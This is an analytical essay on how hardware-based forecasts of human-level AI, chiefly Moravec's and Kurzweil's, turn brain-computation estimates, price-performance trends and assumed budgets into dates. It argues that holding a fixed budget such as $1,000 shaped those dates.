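# Fixed-budget assumptions in hardware-based forecasts of human-level AI

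## How does a hardware-based forecast turn computer prices into a date?

Hardware-based forecasts use the falling price of computers to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Human-level AI here means AI that can do roughly every intellectual task a person can. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does and how quickly computers are getting cheaper, then finds the year when a machine that fast will cost no more than a chosen sum. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, made such forecasts from the 1970s on, and the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil later popularized them.

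In a Forbes piece reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10 quadrillion calculations a second. Based on the chip industry's projections, he expected that much computing to cost $1,000 by around 2020. Neuroscience can inform the estimate of the brain's speed, and the price of computing can be extrapolated from records, but the $1,000 is someone's judgement of what such a machine is worth.

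### Requirement, price-performance and budget

The requirement, R, is brain-equivalent computing power, the operations per second a computer needs in order to do what a human brain does. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, scaled up from the retina and estimated R at 100 million MIPS. MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Later writers mostly count floating-point operations, or FLOP. A FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation (Carlsmith 2020, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*). FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures speed, so a computer that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a year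 performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The choice of unit has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that MIPS figures depend heavily on the benchmark and the chip's design. Moravec replied that his benchmarks usually agreed to better than a factor of two. In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, converted Moravec's brain estimate from MIPS to FLOP/s using a formula for how the two measures relate in real computers. She got 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, while a one-for-one conversion would give 10^14. On the price trend she assumed, that threefold difference shifts the date by about two years.

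Uncertainty about the brain is far larger. Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities. He found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, a range of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%.

Price-performance, P, is the computing speed that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom at first used the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer. In a postscript of 2000, he switched to the computing power that a given sum buys, say $100 million, because designers were by then gaining speed from many processors working in parallel. The yearly growth of P, in orders of magnitude, is p. Doubling every year makes p 0.30, and doubling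 every two years makes it 0.15. Grace's estimate of a tenfold gain roughly every four years makes it about 0.25.

The remaining input is the budget, B, the amount someone will pay for the machine. Moravec and Kurzweil gave it as a purchase price. Grace started from a wage instead. She estimated that a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid around $50 an hour should be worth about $1 million.

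### The crossing condition

In year t the budget buys B × P(t) operations per second. The crossing date is the first year in which

B × P(t) ≥ R.

Suppose that price-performance stands at P0 today and grows by p orders of magnitude a year, so that P(t) = P0 × 10^(p × t), and suppose that B stays the same throughout. Taking logarithms to base 10 turns the multiplication into addition, and solving for the waiting time T gives

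T = log10(R / (B × P0)) / p.

The logarithm is the gap, in orders of magnitude, between the computing power needed to do the brain's work and what the budget buys today. Dividing this gap by p gives the number of years falling prices take to close it. If the budget already buys enough, T is zero or negative, and the crossing date is today or in the past.

As an invented example, suppose the requirement is 10^15 FLOP/s, a dollar buys 10^8 FLOP/s today, price-performance grows tenfold every four years, and the forecaster allows $1,000. Today $1,000 buys 10^11 FLOP/s, which is four orders of magnitude too little. At 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, the wait is sixteen years. The wait would be twelve years if a tenth of the computing power were enough, or if the forecaster had allowed $10,000.

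Published forecasts use the same arithmetic. An article from the Foresight Institute, an American organisation best known for promoting nanotechnology, put the gap between a top-end personal computer and a neuron-level simulation of the brain at five orders of magnitude. It put the gain from Moore's law, the observation that chips double in capacity every one to two years, at 2.5 orders a decade "at the same price level". At that rate, 0.25 orders a year, the gap closes in twenty years, which gave a date in the late 2020s. While discussing his paper with the economist Robin Hanson in March 1998, Moravec built a still simpler model. In that model, a researcher's workstation has 100 MIPS, full human performance takes 10^8 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. Halving the cost each year gains 0.30 orders of magnitude a year, so the gap of six orders closes and AI arrives in year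 20.

This calculation assumes that p stays constant. Moravec believed that the doubling time had already shrunk from two years to one and might shrink further, while Bostrom was unwilling to rely on Moore's law for more than about fifteen years ahead. A growing budget would also shorten the wait, since its growth adds to p.

### What a crossing date leaves out

In the crossing year, a buyer with B dollars can get a computer as fast as a brain, but people may not know what to run on it. By some estimates of the brain's speed, this has already happened. In 2005 Bostrom noted in a postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer, at 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, had passed Moravec's figure for the brain, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Ten years later Grace calculated that computing at Moravec's rate cost about $3 an hour, so if Moravec was right about the brain, and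 if hardware mattered a lot more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. By 2020 a single graphics chip, the V100, delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s for around $10,000 on Carlsmith's figures, so ten of them would on paper have reached his figure of 10^15 for the brain. He warned that this did not put human-level systems within reach. A computer also needs enough memory, and fast enough connections to it, to keep its processors from sitting idle.

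Hardware may still be important, since the brain's work may take far more computing than Moravec thought. But this is evidence against R being low and the software problem also being easy.

A machine learning system has to be trained before it can do anything useful, so forecasters can quantify part of what it takes to get from a fast computer to a working AI by estimating the computation that training requires. Training compute is used once, to produce the system, while running compute is what each copy uses whenever it works. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP per picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. A V100 GPU at full speed could in principle classify ten thousand pictures a second with it, but would need more than a day to train it.

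In the classic forecasts, R is the computing power needed to run the AI. A forecast about training uses the same inequality, but R becomes a total amount of computation, in FLOP, and P becomes FLOP per dollar. Carlsmith saw an advantage in this change. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write, so a training requirement also begins to measure how hard the software is to create. Moravec had already distinguished training from running in 1998. He expected big computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the one inside a robot, to do the learning, and the manufacturer to copy the results into every robot it sold. But he set his price limit on the robot's computer, not the factory's.

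### Sufficient, necessary, or setting the pace

What a forecaster can infer about the arrival of AI from a crossing date depends on how they think hardware and software are connected. Someone who considers hardware sufficient can treat the crossing date as the arrival date. Grace describes what would have to be true for that to work: the brain relies on easy algorithmic ideas, and the first group with enough hardware succeeds after trying for a bit. Carlsmith is right that neither Moravec nor Kurzweil explicitly held this view, though Moravec came closer to it early in his career than he did later. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. His adviser at Stanford, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, called the claim "simply false". McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"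 by Hans Moravec*, saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that existing computers could achieve it if programmed well enough. If he was right, no price curve can yield a date, because the obstacle is a missing idea. McCarthy conceded, however, that the shortest path might well include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

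Kurzweil called brain-level hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. On this view, AI arrives when both the hardware and the software are ready, so the software date needs its own argument. Kurzweil argued that brain scanning and brain modelling improve exponentially, so engineers will be able to copy the brain's methods by the time they can afford the hardware. This is the weaker half of his case. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a commentary on his 2005 book, points out that he argues the software will develop fast but never measures its progress in years or against that of the hardware. Bostrom also estimated the two separately. He dated the hardware by Moore's law and allowed perhaps fifteen years for the neuroscience, which he labelled a wild guess. If the software comes last, the hardware to run a human-level mind will already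 be cheap and plentiful, a situation that another Foresight Institute article describes as an overhang.

By 1998 Moravec held a position in between, that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". On this view, researchers still have to write the software, but they make progress about as fast as their machines improve. His evidence was that AI programs had stagnated while running on about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, and that machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country once researchers had more computing power. Hanson thought the sample was skewed. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they expected computing power to limit progress there. In the fields they chose, they blamed slow progress on how much knowledge a program needs. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires enormous amounts of both computing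 power and knowledge. That explains why he expected hardware to matter in every field, but it does not show that the knowledge would become available as fast as hardware improved.

Hanson also asked why, if the median researcher's computer sets the pace, a project shouldn't buy supercomputers for a few people and dismiss everyone else. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers and their workstations cost $200 million a year, half of it for the workstations. Firing half of the researchers and doubling the computing power of the rest could bring AI in year 19. Firing seven-eighths could bring it in year 17. With only ten people, each using a supercomputer that costs $10 million a year, the hardware would be ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error, and Hanson observed that the model didn't account for how the number of trials depends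 on the number of researchers. Every version has the same computing requirement, the same price trend and the same $100 million a year of spending on computers, so the hardware date moves by six years only because more of that money goes into each machine.

Budgets for AI computers had mostly been falling for decades. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, recalls $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and personal computers at a few thousand dollars by the 1990s. Over those years B fell about as fast as P rose, so B × P stayed at 1 MIPS. According to Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his own assumption about what people would pay also fell, from a few billion dollars in the 1970s to $1,000 in the 1990s. Grace used similar price data but thought that someone would build an AI once it cost $1 million, and so placed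 the affordable machine a little over a decade earlier than Moravec did.

People choose the budget B, and they had revised it by several orders of magnitude within a single career. Yet each of the classic forecasts keeps B at the value its author chose while computers improve for decades. The question is how much of the forecasts' error comes from that assumption and how much comes from mistakes about the brain, the price trend or the software.

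## What budgets did Moravec assume, and why did he settle on $1,000?

Moravec's budget for a brain-equivalent computer fell from a few billion dollars in the early 1970s to $1,000 by the 1990s. By his own 2004 account, he lowered the budget each time he lost hope in a source of funding. Meanwhile, he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10^12 operations per second to 10^13 and then 10^14. Both changes meant that the price of computing had to fall further before the budget could buy such a machine.

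### From an Apollo project to a cheap computer

Moravec's first estimate came from his work on robot vision. He was trying to make a PDP-10, the standard mainframe in AI laboratories, interpret stereo images, but it was far too slow. He put the brain at about a trillion operations per second, a million times the PDP-10's speed. When he wrote this up in 1974, he also charted the price of a transistor, which fell from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. Intel was by then making a whole computer on a chip, and Moravec thought engineers might wire a million of them together in about ten years, at a cost of a few billion dollars, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. Researchers would develop the algorithms on the machine as it grew.

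By the end of the 1970s, Moravec could see that nobody was going to fund an Apollo programme for AI. He then supposed that AI might get as much effort as the weapons laboratories had, in which case a supercomputer would have enough computing power for human-level AI in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even this seemed unlikely, so he extrapolated the price of ordinary computers instead and arrived at 2020 or 2030.

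His essays from the time complicate this story. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) expected hardware equivalent to a human in ten years for the price of a "medium large computer", about a million dollars. He started from a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, made of a small processor and memory that together cost $1,000 in bulk. He reckoned that a million of these, costing a billion dollars, should match a brain. He expected the price to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, because microprocessors were about to find a mass market, as transistor radios and pocket calculators had before them. He then expected it to fall tenfold, the usual rate, in the following five years, which would bring the total from a billion dollars to a million.

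Separate computers would not be much use unless they were connected, and Moravec spends many pages on how to connect them in the longer version of the essay, the one McCarthy criticised. He designed a network that sorts messages by destination and priority, so that any processor can send to any other. He thought the network would cost no more than the processors, so it would at most double the budget.

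The few billion dollars he remembered in 2004 may be roughly what such a machine would have cost at once, and the essay's million dollars what it would cost after ten years of waiting. Either way, by 1976 he no longer thought a programme on the scale of Apollo was necessary. He also supposed that, if software kept pace, machines able to think as well as humans would begin to appear along with the million-dollar hardware. He expected another 15 years to bring human equivalence "into the pocket calculator price range". In 1998 he instead made cheap hardware a condition for AI.

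The weapons-laboratory forecast doesn't fit a pattern of shrinking budgets either. The largest scientific computers sold for around $10 million in 1976, ten times the budget in the essay, yet Moravec's predicted wait doubled from ten years to 20. If he had a single such machine in mind, lower spending can't explain the longer wait. He must have become less optimistic about prices, and he was right to. According to his 1998 history of AI computing, the power of a PDP-10 didn't come down to $1,000 until 1990.

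### Two prices in *Mind Children*

Moravec made the case for cheap computers in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. People still disagree about what the book predicted, mainly because it gives two budgets. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, treats it as a forecast of human-level AI in 2010 and as an early failure of a method that he says never works. Several people who know this literature well objected in the comments.

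Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quoted the sentence he took to be the source of the 2010 date. In it, Moravec says that if computers keep improving at the same rate, a supercomputer costing $10 million will reach 10 trillion operations per second, enough for a humanlike machine, before 2010. A personal computer costing $1,000 will reach the same speed by 2030. Christiano read the surrounding text as predicting major effects from AI sometime between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars.

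Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, passed on a claim that Moravec's book predicts human-level AI for 2028, because a heading on page 68 reads "Human equivalence in 40 years". He then skimmed the book and found that the 40 years referred to the computing power of a personal computer. He also found a looser statement that the machines themselves would surpass humans in every important way within 50 years. The pseudonymous essayist gwern argued that Moravec had promised only cheap hardware in the 2020s. On gwern's reading, serious research can start only once people have that hardware.

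Yudkowsky replied that Moravec may have been updating a wrong argument in 1998, after ten more years had made his earlier prediction look less likely. This is a fair answer to gwern, whose details match the 1998 paper rather than the 1988 book, but it doesn't answer Christiano and Kokotajlo, who were working from the book.

The book supports the 40-year forecast better than the 2010 one. To reach 2010, a reader has to assume that someone would spend $10 million on a computer for AI, and that AI would follow as soon as the computer was fast enough. By his own account, Moravec had given up on an AI supercomputer before he wrote the book, so he turned to cheap machines. His recollection may be biased towards the forecast that has aged better, but the 40-year heading appears in the book.

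*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a forecast published in December 2025, still repeats the 2010 date, according to which Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. In the same account, he moved the date to 2040 in 1999, a change of 30 years. But Kokotajlo's 50 years, counted from 1988, end in 2038. If that was Moravec's original date for human-level machines, he moved it by only two years.

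Moravec himself slightly misremembered the book too. In 2004 he recalled predicting 10 trillion operations per second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, but the book's figure is $1,000. The dates are compatible, because a fall from $10 million to $1,000 in twenty years is four orders of magnitude, or 0.2 a year, which at a steady rate puts the price at $10,000 around 2025. But the book's figure shows that his budget had already fallen to $1,000 by 1988. It stayed there for the next decade, while his estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold.

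### From the retina to the brain

The later estimate of the brain starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, chose it because biologists understand it unusually well and because robot vision programs do similar work. The optic nerve that leaves the retina has about a million fibres. Each carries a signal about one patch of the image, such as an edge or a movement, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina's work therefore comes to

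1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina, the whole brain needs

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec estimated the computing power that very efficient programs would need to imitate groups of about a thousand neurons. He thought this estimate was probably too low for simulating the neurons one by one, since it allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second.

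*Mind Children* used the same figure for the retina but scaled it up to the brain differently. In the 1980s Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. He had reached his earliest figure, 10^12, by estimating how often the brain's neurons switch and comparing that with the switching in computer circuits. None of these revisions came from measuring the brain's computing, so the hundredfold rise mostly shows how much the answer depends on the method.

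Anders Sandberg, who reviewed the paper alongside Hanson, doubted that the retina could stand in for the brain. The retina is highly optimised, fairly uniform and necessarily flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also preferred to compare the retina and brain by neuron count. The retina has about 10^8 neurons and the brain 10^11 to 10^12, so the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his numbers imply that it is too large by that much. His second estimate, based on the signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex, was 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

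Moravec answered that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice the size, with the same energy and material. It should therefore maximize computation per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He admitted that an estimate based on the retina could still be too high or too low. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, evolution may have packed computing more densely into it than into the rest of the brain. Or the need to be transparent may have limited the retina's computing.

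Moravec also checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position. That made Deep Blue equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one thirtieth is the value needed to make the two figures agree.

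The brain estimate and the budget together determine how much computing a dollar must buy before the forecast comes true. The table lists this amount for each forecast, assuming that a late-1970s supercomputer cost $10 million.

| Forecast | Brain, operations per second | Budget | Date | Operations per second needed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s, as recalled in 2004 | 10^12 | A few billion dollars | Mid-1980s | A few hundred |
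| 1976 essay | 10^12 | $1 million | 1986 | 10^6 |
| End of the 1970s, as recalled in 2004 | 10^12 | One supercomputer | About 2000 | 10^5 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million | Before 2010 | 10^6 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | By 2030 | 10^10 |
| 1998 paper | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | 10^11 |

The requirement per dollar grows by more than eight orders of magnitude from the first row to the last. Two of these come from the brain estimate and the rest from the budget. The 1976 essay and the 1988 supercomputer forecast both require a million operations per dollar, but Moravec's predicted date was more than twenty years later in the 1988 forecast, entirely because of what he believed about prices.

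### One "ersatz-human" for $20 million

In 1998 the most powerful supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power. He expected their successors to exceed that estimate by about 2008, but for economic reasons he expected the hardware for AI to arrive in the 2020s.

Moravec asked why anyone would tie up a rare $20 million machine to develop "one ersatz-human" when millions of cheap original humans are available. Scientists needed those machines for physical simulations, which nothing cheaper could do. Using one to imitate a person would mean giving up those simulations for work that anyone could already do. He argued that a machine that does what people do would be worth having only once it was cheaper than a person, so AI research had to wait until the machine's "brains" cost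 about $1,000, the price he suggested.

Moravec's date of the 2020s for a $1,000 machine follows from the price trend. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), personal computers reached 100 MIPS in 1997, a millionth of his estimate for the brain. Closing that gap takes about twenty doublings, which would end in 2017 at the one-year doubling time he saw in the late 1990s, or in 2027 at the 18-month doubling time of the 1980s. The 2020s were therefore a fairly cautious choice. The shorter doubling time also explains why his date did not get later when his brain estimate rose tenfold.

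The argument explains why nobody would run a single artificial clerk on a supercomputer, but it doesn't establish a limit of $1,000. A machine that only has to cost less than a human could cost far more than $1,000. In the simple model that Moravec sent to Hanson the same year, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, so a $100,000 computer that did the same work would pay for itself in about a year, ignoring running costs. Grace later made much the same objection with a calculation based on wages.

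Moravec never explains why he chose $1,000, but it was a natural figure for him. His chart of computing since 1900 shows how many MIPS $1,000 would buy in each year. It was also the price of a low-end personal computer in 1990, the cheapest machine in his history of AI research. Moravec was also a roboticist, and he told Hanson that he hoped for a commercial robot industry that would eventually be much bigger than the information industry of the day. To sell robots on that scale, a company needs a computer cheap enough to put in each one.

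The $1,000 is a budget for a product, while the $20 million machine in Moravec's argument is there "to develop" the first one. Once developed, the program can be copied at almost no cost. Moravec pointed out that speech programs took months or years to train, but that each customer's copy was "born" fully educated. His robots were to get their skills in the same way, from big computers at the factory. A company can therefore spread the cost of the supercomputer over every robot it sells.

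Moravec's plan for training implies a larger budget. If $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing, a factory computer 1,000 times as powerful costs about $1 million. If prices halved every year, a manufacturer willing to pay that much could have bought one brain's worth of computing about ten years before it cost $1,000. Moravec didn't use this larger budget in his dates. He doubted that ten researchers with supercomputers could build an AI early, and he told Hanson that even if they did, they might have to wait several more years for it to become affordable, because few applications were worth $10 million a year.

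Few applications are worth the price of a supercomputer if the AI is only as good as one person. Moravec made that comparison in his economic argument of 1998, but in 1976 he had expected far more from such machines. They would work tirelessly, and he thought their most significant use would be as programmers and engineers who improve their own hardware and software, making each generation smarter than the last. He also asked what a really big computer would be like once pocket calculators could out-think humans. Someone who takes these possibilities seriously has a reason to pay for the big computer first, but the 1998 argument leaves them out.

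### The big freeze

History also supported Moravec's choice. AI programs were stuck at about 1 MIPS for thirty years, a period he called "the big freeze". General computing power grew a hundred thousandfold in that time, but AI researchers moved to cheaper and cheaper computers.

In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. Many used the IBM 704, which provided a good fraction of a MIPS and cost about as much as a supercomputer did in 1998. The first programs for reasoning and translation disappointed their sponsors. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government kept funding AI at a moderate level in case it succeeded after all. This funding paid for machines such as the PDP-1 and PDP-6, which cost a few million dollars and still provided a good fraction of a MIPS. Moravec's own web page gives a higher figure of $10 million for the mid-1960s.

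Military funding fell sharply after the Vietnam War, and for almost all of the 1970s researchers made do with PDP-10s, million-dollar machines that ran at just under 1 MIPS. Late in the decade, the manufacturer gave the Stanford laboratory a 1.5 MIPS model. Funding improved a little in the early 1980s, but more groups shared it, and many bought VAX computers at $100,000 for 1 MIPS. By the mid-1980s, a Sun-3 workstation with about the same speed cost about $10,000. In 1990, a low-end personal computer provided 1 MIPS for $1,000, and Moravec remarks that "there was no need to go any lower". From then on, he says, the power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

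Over those thirty years the price of an AI researcher's computer fell by a factor of about 10,000, so anyone who had expected budgets to grow would have been badly wrong. Given that decline, assuming a constant budget of $1,000 seems almost too optimistic.

Moravec gives two explanations for the freeze. In one place he says that the money available fell as fast as computing became cheaper. In another he says that a large increase in the number of machines absorbed the gains. If the second is right, the field as a whole may have had plenty of computing power that someone could have pooled. When Hanson pressed him on this, Moravec replied that the few million dollars spent on AI over the decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer, let alone paid for its upkeep. He said that giving the equipment from 99% of the sites to the other 1% would have made each of those a hundred times more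 powerful, equal to about seven years of progress, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that each remaining researcher would still have ten times as much money, since a tenth of the funding would be shared among a hundredth of the people.

AI researchers faced obstacles besides money. McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need more computing power, and the big machines that did reach AI laboratories were hard to use. In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the maker of the Connection Machine, trying to run his robot's mapping program on a model with 4,096 small processors. He tried half a dozen ways but never got more than about 40 MIPS, because the processors spent too long passing data to one another. Two workstations like the 20 MIPS one on his desk would have done as well. A forecaster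 who assumes a larger budget must therefore also assume that researchers can use the extra hardware, which they often couldn't in 1992.

Still, the freeze is weaker evidence for a constant budget than it looks. Moravec says sponsors cut back because the results were poor, and by 1998 he was describing a thaw, with much better results. Funding that fell because of poor results may rise with good ones, and thirty years of poor results can't rule that out.

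Moravec's exceptions also show that some organisations already paid for far more than a personal computer when they expected the results to be worth it. Chess programs had run on supercomputers or comparable special machines for decades. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel sponsored computer chess because matches brought computer companies millions of dollars' worth of free advertising. Oil companies and intelligence agencies gave their pattern-analysis programs regular access to the largest computers, which Moravec attributed to the high return on investment.

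In March 1998, Moravec told Hanson that Microsoft or some other company might decide to give its AI researchers much more computing power. He expected this to speed up the work somewhat, though not in proportion to the extra power, and he did not account for it in his forecast dates.

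## What budgets did Kurzweil and the brain-emulation forecasters assume?

Kurzweil's best-known dates are based on the same $1,000 budget as Moravec's, which he treats as the price of a personal computer. Researchers who study whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular brain into software, assumed a project budget of $1 million or more. Kurzweil expected total world spending on computing to grow, but neither he nor the emulation forecasters let the budget for a single machine grow over time.

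### Kurzweil's $1,000 dates

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the human brain in 2019. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he kept this estimate but expected personal computers to match the brain slightly later, around 2020 in the main text and around 2023 in his mathematical model. In Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*, he expected the same $1,000 machine in about twenty years.

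The model is a curve that Kurzweil fitted to the prices and speeds of twentieth-century computers:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11).

Kurzweil held the budget at $1,000 from 1900 to the end of the twenty-first century. In his forecast, the exponent itself grows exponentially, so the yearly gain in price-performance, p, rises from about 0.07 orders of magnitude in 1900 to 0.25 in 2000 and 0.33 in 2023. From 2000 on, he also assumed the kind of calculation that neural networks use, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary calculation. He estimated that this was equivalent to about six years of progress.

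By 2005, in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil had halved the requirement to 10^16. The studies he reviewed gave estimates of 10^14 or 10^15, and he chose a higher figure to be cautious. On his price projections, an ordinary personal computer would reach 10^16 in 2025. He then moved the date to around 2020, partly because chips designed for one repetitive task can do up to a thousand times more calculation per dollar than general-purpose ones. He also counted on idle capacity. At least 99% of the capacity of computers on the Internet was unused, so anyone who could use it would multiply their computing power by another hundred or thousand.

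Borrowing computers has little to do with what $1,000 buys, because their owners have already paid for them. A machine that matches the brain this way may cost far more than $1,000 in total, even if its user doesn't pay the difference. Kurzweil counted the gain from borrowing as better price-performance, but he could just as well have counted it as a larger budget.

Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain about ten years before personal computers did, by 2010 in the essay and early in the 2010s in the book. He gave no price for these supercomputers, but his formula implies one. For 2010 it gives about 10^12 calculations per second for $1,000, so 2 × 10^16 would cost roughly $18 million if supercomputers provided as much computation per dollar as other computers. That is close to the price of the $20 million machine that Moravec thought nobody would waste on imitating a person.

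Kurzweil gave a separate date for human-level AI. In 2005 he expected the software to take about a decade longer than the $1,000 hardware. AI Impacts notes that he predicted that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's conversation from a person's. A larger budget would therefore have brought his hardware date forward without necessarily changing his date for AI.

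The exact budget made little difference to Kurzweil's forecast. He calculated that if the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he thought, the delay would be only about eight years. By the same reasoning, a budget of $1 million instead of $1,000 would move his forecast about eight years earlier.

### A chart with no budget in it

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of price-performance. In the 2001 version, he plotted 49 calculators and computers by their speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. He considered speed per unit of cost the best measure of progress because it reflects better computer design as well as smaller transistors. Dividing by price also lets him put machines of every size on one curve, but the curve doesn't show what each machine cost. A $10 million mainframe and a $1,000 personal computer appear at the same height if the mainframe is 10,000 times as fast.

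A gain in performance per dollar can hide how much of the improvement comes from lower prices, as one of Kurzweil's favourite comparisons shows. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he recalls that students at MIT shared an IBM 7094, which filled half a building and cost tens of millions of dollars. He says that the computer in a mobile phone is a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, which makes a billionfold gain per dollar. Six of those nine orders of magnitude come from the lower price and only three from the higher speed. Someone who still spent tens of millions of dollars, at the phone's price-performance, would get the same billionfold gain per dollar but have a machine a billion times as powerful as the 7094 and a million times as powerful as the phone.

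This hardly mattered for Kurzweil's original purpose. In *AI escape velocity*, a 2024 interview with the venture capital firm Bessemer, he explains that he devised such charts to time his own projects. He worked on reading printed text in the 1970s because it needed relatively little calculation, and turned to speech recognition, which needed more, in the 1980s. An inventor knows roughly what customers will pay and wants to know when the necessary computing will be cheap enough. Moravec had similar reasons for wanting a cheap computer in each robot. But a forecaster who wants to know when someone will first build an AI has to consider what the largest buyer would pay.

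In the 2024 version of the chart, which covers 1939 to 2023, calculations per second per constant dollar rose from 0.000007 to 130 billion, a gain of about 16 orders of magnitude, or 0.19 orders of magnitude a year. At the 2023 figure, $1,000 buys 1.3 × 10^14 calculations per second, about an eightieth of the 10^16 that Kurzweil had expected around 2020. By his own later data, prices fell more slowly than he had forecast, and the brain-equivalent computer of his 2005 book would have cost about $77,000 in 2023. A research project could easily afford that, although it is more than many people could spend on a personal computer.

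### Spending in Kurzweil's models

Kurzweil did let spending grow in two of his arguments. The first is the mathematical model of 2001. It starts with three quantities: V, the computing power of a device of constant cost; W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and N, the world's spending on computation. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing people use:

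dW/dt = constant × N × V.

If N is constant, W and V both grow exponentially. If N grows exponentially, V's percentage growth rate also rises, so V grows faster than any ordinary exponential. Kurzweil's written solution has only the square of time in the exponent, which doesn't quite match his equation, but the curve he fitted to the data has the right form.

More spending thus leads to better computers for everyone, but it does not give any one buyer a bigger computer, since V always refers to a device of constant cost. Kurzweil used spending growth in the model to explain why the price curve bends upwards. A project that bought more of these devices every year would benefit both from the improved prices and from its own growing budget.

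The second argument is his case for 2045 as the date of the Singularity, his name for technological change so fast and profound that it breaks the continuity of human history. AI Impacts reconstructed it from passages in the 2005 book. In the early 2030s, Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy about 10^17 calculations per second. The world was spending more than $10^11 a year on computation when he wrote, and he expects this to rise to $10^12 by 2030. A year's spending then buys

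($10^12 / $1,000) × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second.

Ten billion human brains at 10^16 calculations per second each also come to 10^26, so each year's new computers in the early 2030s would match the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil doesn't consider this profound enough for a Singularity. By the mid-2040s, however, he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second, so the same $10^12 a year would buy 10^35, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

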